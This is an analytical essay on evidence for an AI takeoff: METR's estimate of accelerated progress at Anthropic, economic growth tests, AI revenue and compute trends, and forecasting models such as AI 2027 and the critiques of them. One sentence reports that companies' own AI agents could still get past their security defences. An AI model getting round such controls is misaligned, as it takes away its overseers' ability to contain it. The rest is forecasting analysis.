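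| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Acceleration of at least 1.5 |
| Before METR's assessment | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration of about 1.7 |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

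The last two statements are compatible. Anthropic based its decision of 10 November on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under its policy, expecting a doubled pace is enough. But because the decision is partly a forecast, it should not count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but the statistical evidence is weaker. The interval for the AECI ratio extends down to 1.5. METR also compared the recent pace with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was faster than that average, the policy's ratio is lower than METR's.

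### One step up or continuing acceleration

A doubled rate since October 2025 is a single speed-up, and progress would be continuing to accelerate only if the rate had kept rising after that. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. If that also holds for the AECI, horizons doubled every four months before the change and about every two months after it.

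*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) makes the strongest case for a single step, in a comment that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist added after METR's report came out. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because AI agents were not yet good enough in 2024.

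This explanation fits the all-developer ratio of 1.4, the steady trend in Epoch AI's public data, and METR's view that factors other than AI were important at the beginning. But METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the present speed-up to AI. Both explanations could be right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance then became the main cause as the early gains faded. The published evidence does not show whether this happened.

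The pace may have kept rising. METR mentions recent increases in some growth rates, and dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. But the rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 across Anthropic's and METR's estimates doesn't measure that increase, because each figure is an average since the break and part of the difference comes from adding unreleased models.

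The next few models should help distinguish the possibilities. The table shows the expected gain in AECI points after October 2026 in three cases. In the third case, the rate of gain rises smoothly from 29 to 58 points per year over 12 months.

| Pace after October 2026 | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 15 points a year | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Stays at 29 points a year | 7 | 15 | 29 |
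| Doubles over the year | 8 | 17 | 42 |

After six months, a steady pace and a doubling pace would differ by only about three points. That difference would be hard to detect, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was more than six points wide. A return to the old pace would show up sooner. After a year, steady and accelerating progress would differ by 13 points, which should be visible even on a noisy index if its benchmarks have not saturated.

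METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more detailed information. Even without a bottleneck, acceleration would continue only if the self-improvement loop compounds. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that it will, and that a naive extrapolation would then reach superintelligence within a year.

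Tom Davidson (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. If extra AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress without a matching increase in the growth of compute, the strictest version of the compute bottleneck argument is wrong. But a shortage of compute, or algorithms that depend on scale, could still limit progress later. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration does not sustain itself.

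## Economic data: revenue, computing power and output

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate for Anthropic. Economic data are easier to check, and they measure what a takeoff would eventually change. But many things besides AI affect them, and some would take years to reflect a takeoff.

### Whether a four-year doubling comes first

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As AI Impacts quotes it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. In a slow takeoff, output should also double over eight years before it first doubles in two.

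The economist David Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. That is growth of about 3.7% a year. Doubling in eight years requires 9% a year, and doubling in four years requires 19%. In a slow takeoff, published statistics would show annual growth averaging at least 19% over a four-year period before the first year in which output doubled. In a fast takeoff, growth could look nearly normal until shortly before that year.

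The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI output simply adds to human output. The table extends this example, with human output growing 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI's share of output just before the first one-year doubling | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
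| 3-fold | 49% | 119% |
| 4-fold | 33% | 67% |
| 10-fold | 11% | 26% |

The takeoff counts as slow in the first row and fast in the other two, although AI output grows at a constant percentage rate in all three. The criterion therefore measures how much warning output statistics would give, not whether AI progress is accelerating.

Adjusting for inflation adds a difficulty. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket 10,000 times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The basket still costs about half its original price, so the same income buys only about twice as many baskets.

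### Ten thousand years of acceleration

World output has never grown by 19% a year, but its growth rate has risen many times. Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of output took, in round numbers.

| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

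In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they apparently chose as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper offered an explanation for hyperbolic growth and tested it on population figures going back a million years. More people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea, and better technology supports more people. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) applied the hyperbola to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Its central estimate corresponds to an exponent p of 1.55 in the basic growth equation, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

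Roodman's model also includes random shocks, such as plagues. In one simulated history that starts in 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date when output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

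The early output data are poor. The figure for 10,000 BCE is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of subsistence income. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the output series mostly tracks population before then. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the record gives less reason to expect explosive growth than others suppose. He finds it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition", a change from one kind of growth to another, rather than one stage in a continuous acceleration.

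Roodman's own checks give this view some support. When he fitted the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. A smooth hyperbola therefore understates how sudden the Industrial Revolution was.

The slowdown since the 1960s and 1970s is a more serious objection. Output has taken longer to double since 1975, and Korotayev's *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* finds that the hyperbolic pattern held only up to the 1970s. Growth since 1990 has also been slower than Roodman's model predicts. If output had followed a simple hyperbola with his exponent, diverging in 2047, it would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, well above the actual rate.

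A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thinks population growth may have driven the historical acceleration. That could explain the slowdown, because richer families now have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces many extra inventors. AI that could do research would restore the link between output and inventors, because a richer economy can build more chips to run it. The long-run record is therefore some evidence that growth speeds up when output can be turned into more researchers, but poor evidence for any particular takeoff date.

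### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in US data. His theory depends on whether information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace labour and other inputs. If it can, it takes over more and more of production, and growth speeds up without limit. In his simulation, where capital improves by 10% every year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

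The table lists the sign each test looks for, Nordhaus's result, and how the Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats the same sign in its July 2026 tracker.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped: hard to estimate consistently |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed: slower than in the 1950s | Neutral |
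| Capital's share of income rises | Passed: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio fell slowly | Dropped: could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Passed | One strong and two mild indicators |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Failed: no broad surge outside information technology | Dropped: no regular estimates |

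Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. He extended the trends behind the two passing tests and estimated that it was about a century away or more. Those dates are the weakest part of his analysis because they assume the trends continue at their past pace, while the hypothesis he was testing is that they will speed up.

The Stanford tracker adds other series, including interest rates and energy use. Two of its 12 indicators show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall. Both strong indicators continue upward trends that began long before current AI, but the lab still counts them as evidence because it compares recent values with a trend held flat after 2010. The neutral indicators include growth in output and in both measures of productivity, which a takeoff should raise most directly.

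### Revenue and the two-company example

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in the national accounts. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Such an acceleration can occur even if no company's growth rate rises. In this invented example, every year company A triples its revenue and company B multiplies its revenue by ten.

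| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 810 |
| Company B | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 11 | 40 | 190 | 1,270 | 10,810 |
| Growth of the total | – | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold | 8.5-fold |

The total's growth rate is the average of the two companies' rates, weighted by their size. It rises as B's share rises, but it can never exceed tenfold. The example is close to reality. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, counting from when each first reached $1 billion in annualised revenue.

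Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep up its pace once it had overtaken OpenAI, and it did not. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) gives quarterly revenue growth of 132%, 144% and 47% for the first three quarters of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At those third-quarter rates, the two companies' combined revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, the same as in 2025.

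Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

Revenue growth can slow even if AI progress doesn't. OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, which lowers revenue for the same amount of use, and Todd had expected a shortage of computing power to hold Anthropic back. The two companies also calculate revenue differently, so their combined revenue is approximate.

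### Progress that companies buy

Much of the revenue pays for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its report *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of roughly double that for 2026.

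Inputs that grow exponentially can produce steady progress without self-improvement. At the rates Ho and colleagues estimated, fivefold growth in compute adds about six points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and better algorithms add about seven. The sum is close to the 14 points a year that the index has gained, although both estimates are rough.

If compute stopped growing, progress of this kind would drop to the seven points that come from algorithms, or fewer if finding better algorithms also takes more and more compute. If capability started growing faster while compute and staff kept growing at their old rates, that would be a useful sign of self-driven progress, which would not depend on extra inputs.

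Progress that comes from buying more computing power is also limited by money and production. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion a year by about the end of 2028. Epoch AI says the whole industry's capital spending is only now approaching that level. The leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world total, which can continue only until they hold most of it.

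### Adoption and productivity

Revenue can grow quickly without AI spreading to many new firms. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while existing customers were spending about nine times as much. If both figures cover the same sales, roughly 70% of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, which is still a small group of firms.

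National productivity has changed far less. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts growth at 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. Even at 2.7% a year, output per hour would take 26 years to double.

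The higher productivity figure might not reflect AI at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. That slowdown is as large as the rise in Brynjolfsson's figures. Technology replacing labour could explain it, but so could firms cutting surplus hours after the pandemic.

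Building data centres can also raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that this investment produced about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that other economists think the effect was minimal, partly because the US imports many of the chips and GDP excludes imports.

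### Which series would move first

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain why AI's economic effects would arrive in stages. Falling prices for AI services show that the industry producing AI is becoming more productive. Other firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit, so their output and the share of income going to AI capital respond later.

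The rental price of chips could rise even earlier, because companies would pay more for chips if the AI workers running on them became much more valuable. Todd notes that the price has usually fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

| Series | Likely timing in a takeoff | Other reasons it might move |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | Early | Shortage of chips or power |
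| Announced investment | Early | Overoptimism |
| Interest rates | Early, if investors expect faster growth | Inflation policy, government debt |
| AI companies' revenue | Early to middle | Price changes, shifts in market share |
| Firms' adoption | Middle | Cheap trials that change little |
| Productivity and capital's share of income | Late | Business cycle, older trends |
| World output | Last | Recovery from a recession |

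Revenue could be misleading at the start of a software-driven takeoff. If a company found its AI more valuable as a researcher than as a product, it would move chips from serving customers to its own research, and its sales would slow while that research sped up.

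## Forecasting models and expert surveys

Economic statistics would confirm a takeoff only after it had begun. To predict when one will begin, forecasters need a rising measure, an assumption about how it will keep rising, and the level it has to reach. Measurements mostly show where the trend is today. How it will keep rising and what level it has to reach are matters of judgement, so forecasters who use the same data can arrive at dates decades apart.

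### Davidson's model of takeoff speed

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated takeoff as a distance that AI developers cover at a certain speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" they need to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that could do 20% of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20%, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

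In the simplest version of Davidson's model, spending, better chips and better algorithms together raise effective compute about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy cut it to five years. Davidson also ran the simulation with many random combinations of inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years, but takeoff took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

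The range is more informative than the median, because Davidson had only weak evidence from biology and machine learning about the size of the gap. In the simplest version of his model, a 100-fold gap would take four years to cross and a million-fold gap would take 12. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and most delays in putting new AI to use.

It is hard to tell whether a takeoff in Davidson's sense has started. He estimated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and that automating 1% would add about $0.5 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $130 billion in autumn 2026. But customers may gain much more than they pay, and revenue reflects how much AI is used rather than what it can do.

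### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, for the scenario AI 2027. An AI qualifies if a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

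The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon. It starts from the 15 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 working months would be enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten working years of 2,000 hours each. He thought six months would be enough on real projects, but required a longer horizon on METR's tasks because they are tidier and METR's human timings are slower. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

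Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Ten working years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

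which comes to 37 months for 16.3 doublings. The table gives the dates for three required horizons, counting from March 2025.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Early 2031 | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 10 years | Early 2039 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| 1,200 years | Mid-2055 | Late 2033 | Summer 2028 |

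Raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to 1,200 years delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by only a year if the doubling time keeps shrinking, but by five years if it stays constant. The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic about the required horizon therefore matters more under a constant doubling time.

The constant doubling time implied an 80% horizon of 56 minutes by late November 2025, and the shortening doubling time implied 60 minutes. Both were probably too high, because METR estimated 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that month.

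The dates in the table leave out several adjustments. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, whichever curve applied. With these adjustments, both got a median in 2027. Lifland gave more weight to a second method, which estimated how long each step would take between passing a benchmark of AI research engineering and doing a company's real work. That method gave him a median of December 2028. After allowing for influences outside the models, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, both later than the scenario's date of 2027.

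### titotal's critique and the revision

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, objected most strongly to the curve with shortening doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time horizon becomes infinite after T/α months. Lifland and Jurkovic's values give 45 months, or December 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon required. A Reddit user ran the published code, which mixes all three curves, with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

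Lifland and Jurkovic also gave α a single value, 10%, with no margin of error. To show how little the data supported that value, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. The curves fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six more curves, each of which could be defended depending on which results one trusts. They reached Lifland's ten-year horizon in mid-2026, at the end of 2026, in mid-2029, in mid-2031, in 2035 and never. The fastest has already proved wrong, since no company had a superhuman coder by autumn 2026.

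Another objection was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI had accelerated research since 2022 by far more than the 3–30% that Jurkovic himself estimated. This discrepancy was largely due to a programming error. For example, if AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists, the factor halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06.

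Correcting the error delayed the median by about nine months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. That correction, changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own changes together moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. In the May 2025 revision, better modeling of diminishing returns to research caused the largest single change, 13 months.

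The AI Futures Project still defended the curve itself, saying it should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability of more than 45%. Besides the argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, it reasoned that long tasks draw on similar skills of planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a 1,000-year project needs to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one. titotal had doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and the world has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog argued that a superhuman AI needs a horizon longer than one person's lifetime of work, which is finite.

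Neither side has direct evidence on tasks that long, so titotal is right that the data did not determine the choice of curve. The model could still have been useful. The AI Futures Project replied that people who choose a career or a policy have to assume something about dates, and that an explicit model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Outsiders can also find mistakes in an explicit model, as titotal did by reading the code. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the scrutiny but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

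Large corrections are common in this field. The AI Futures Project believes that Davidson's model also had key inputs badly wrong, and that correcting them would move the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model and changed the target to an "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This target is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, but its forecast date still depends on how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. Kwa wrote in a January note for METR that changing this one setting can move the date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

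AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of METR's new results. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to four, while Lifland chose 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings his date forward by about six months.

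The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added two alternatives to the time horizon. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his numbers at a time.

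| Assumption | Doublings needed | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central values | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32, as in the full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |

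The AI Futures Project prefers uplift because the required level is much less uncertain than the required horizon. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling, while Lifland's and Jurkovic's original horizons were more than six doublings apart. But nobody knows current uplift well. The estimates of 1.04 and 4 are also about six doublings apart, so the method replaces much of the uncertainty about the required level with uncertainty about the current one.

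The growth rate of uplift is uncertain too. In surveys at Anthropic, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. The first survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Allowing for Mythos Preview's unusually high benchmark scores lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

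The other alternative method extrapolates from revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. They expected growth to slow, so they assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.7-fold a year, which is slightly below that range. At that rate, this method would put the Automated Coder's arrival a little later than they calculated.

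Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and all three feed into the same model of how AI capability grows. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs but could have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his numbers for it.

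The update also added the time developers need to retrain a model before they benefit from better algorithms. This is part of what Ord calls generation time, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a footnote that AI progress in the forecasting model looks exponential for some time and becomes faster than exponential only as an Automated Coder gets close. An exponential trend in today's data is therefore not evidence for or against the forecasting model.

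All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If companies paused development or a government limited training, a later arrival would not show that the model was wrong. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also considered the model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### Grading earlier forecasts

The AI Futures Project also compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario and expresses progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would happen after about 27 months. The project estimated the pace at roughly 65% in April 2026 and at 70–90% in August. At Kokotajlo's figure of about 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

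The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up, because the AI Futures Project changed its grading between the two assessments. It dropped old predictions about benchmarks and computing power and began grading public and internal research uplift separately. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look much slower than on the others. Any single percentage depends on which predictions the graders include and how they combine them.

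Some of AI 2027's predictions can't be graded on speed. The scenario predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project considers a miss. The AI Futures Project also doubts that the leading companies reached the level of security the scenario described, because their own AI agents could still get past their defences. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind has held up well.

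Even for software, the result depends on which evidence the grader uses. Naam compared the scenario's forecast of time horizons with real company tasks and found it far too high, while the authors used a broader mix of measures in their own grading. An assessment by an outside grader using rules fixed in advance would be more convincing than either.

METR's simpler forecast seems to have erred in the opposite direction. In a note for METR, Kwa stood by the original study's extrapolation that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A month after the note, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from there, as in the old trend, it would reach 167 hours by spring 2028. The long-run trend was too slow on METR's tasks, but METR can no longer measure the best models well enough to say by how much.

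### What expert judgement adds

Lifland and Jurkovic also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to use their second method. The forecasters' combined median for a superhuman coder was 2032, four years after Lifland's. The table compares central estimates of how long each step would take after AI mastered the research benchmark, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
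|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and automatic feedback | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low enough cost and high enough speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

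The professionals expected the first step, which METR's time horizons measure, to go faster than Lifland did. Their date is later only because they expected the other steps to take 62 months in total, compared with his 24.5. More tests of work without automatic feedback might settle this disagreement, but a better trend line for time horizons would not have. The weak results METR found in 2026 on tasks that need judgement give some support to the longer estimate.

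Surveys can reach many people, but small differences in wording can change the answer by decades. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when the question was about machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The survey is a good record of what researchers believed at the time, but its dates are too unstable to be good evidence of when AGI will arrive.

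Averaging many forecasts reduces only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by six years. If the errors are independent, the average of ten forecasts is typically wrong by 1.9 years. If half the variance comes from a shared mistake, such as trusting the same chart too much, the average of ten is typically wrong by 4.4 years, and averaging 1,000 forecasts reduces this only to 4.2 years. Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizons, so their agreement is partly the same evidence counted more than once.

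Experts can still add information missing from the trends, such as unpublished results or obstacles they have met in their own work. Lifland's overall median in 2025 was later than his preferred model's because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes, and he now thinks the later date was better. The AI Futures Project also gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research even sooner than it does. If nobody at the AI companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some of them expect one by then is weaker evidence, because an industry this large would probably include a few optimists anyway.
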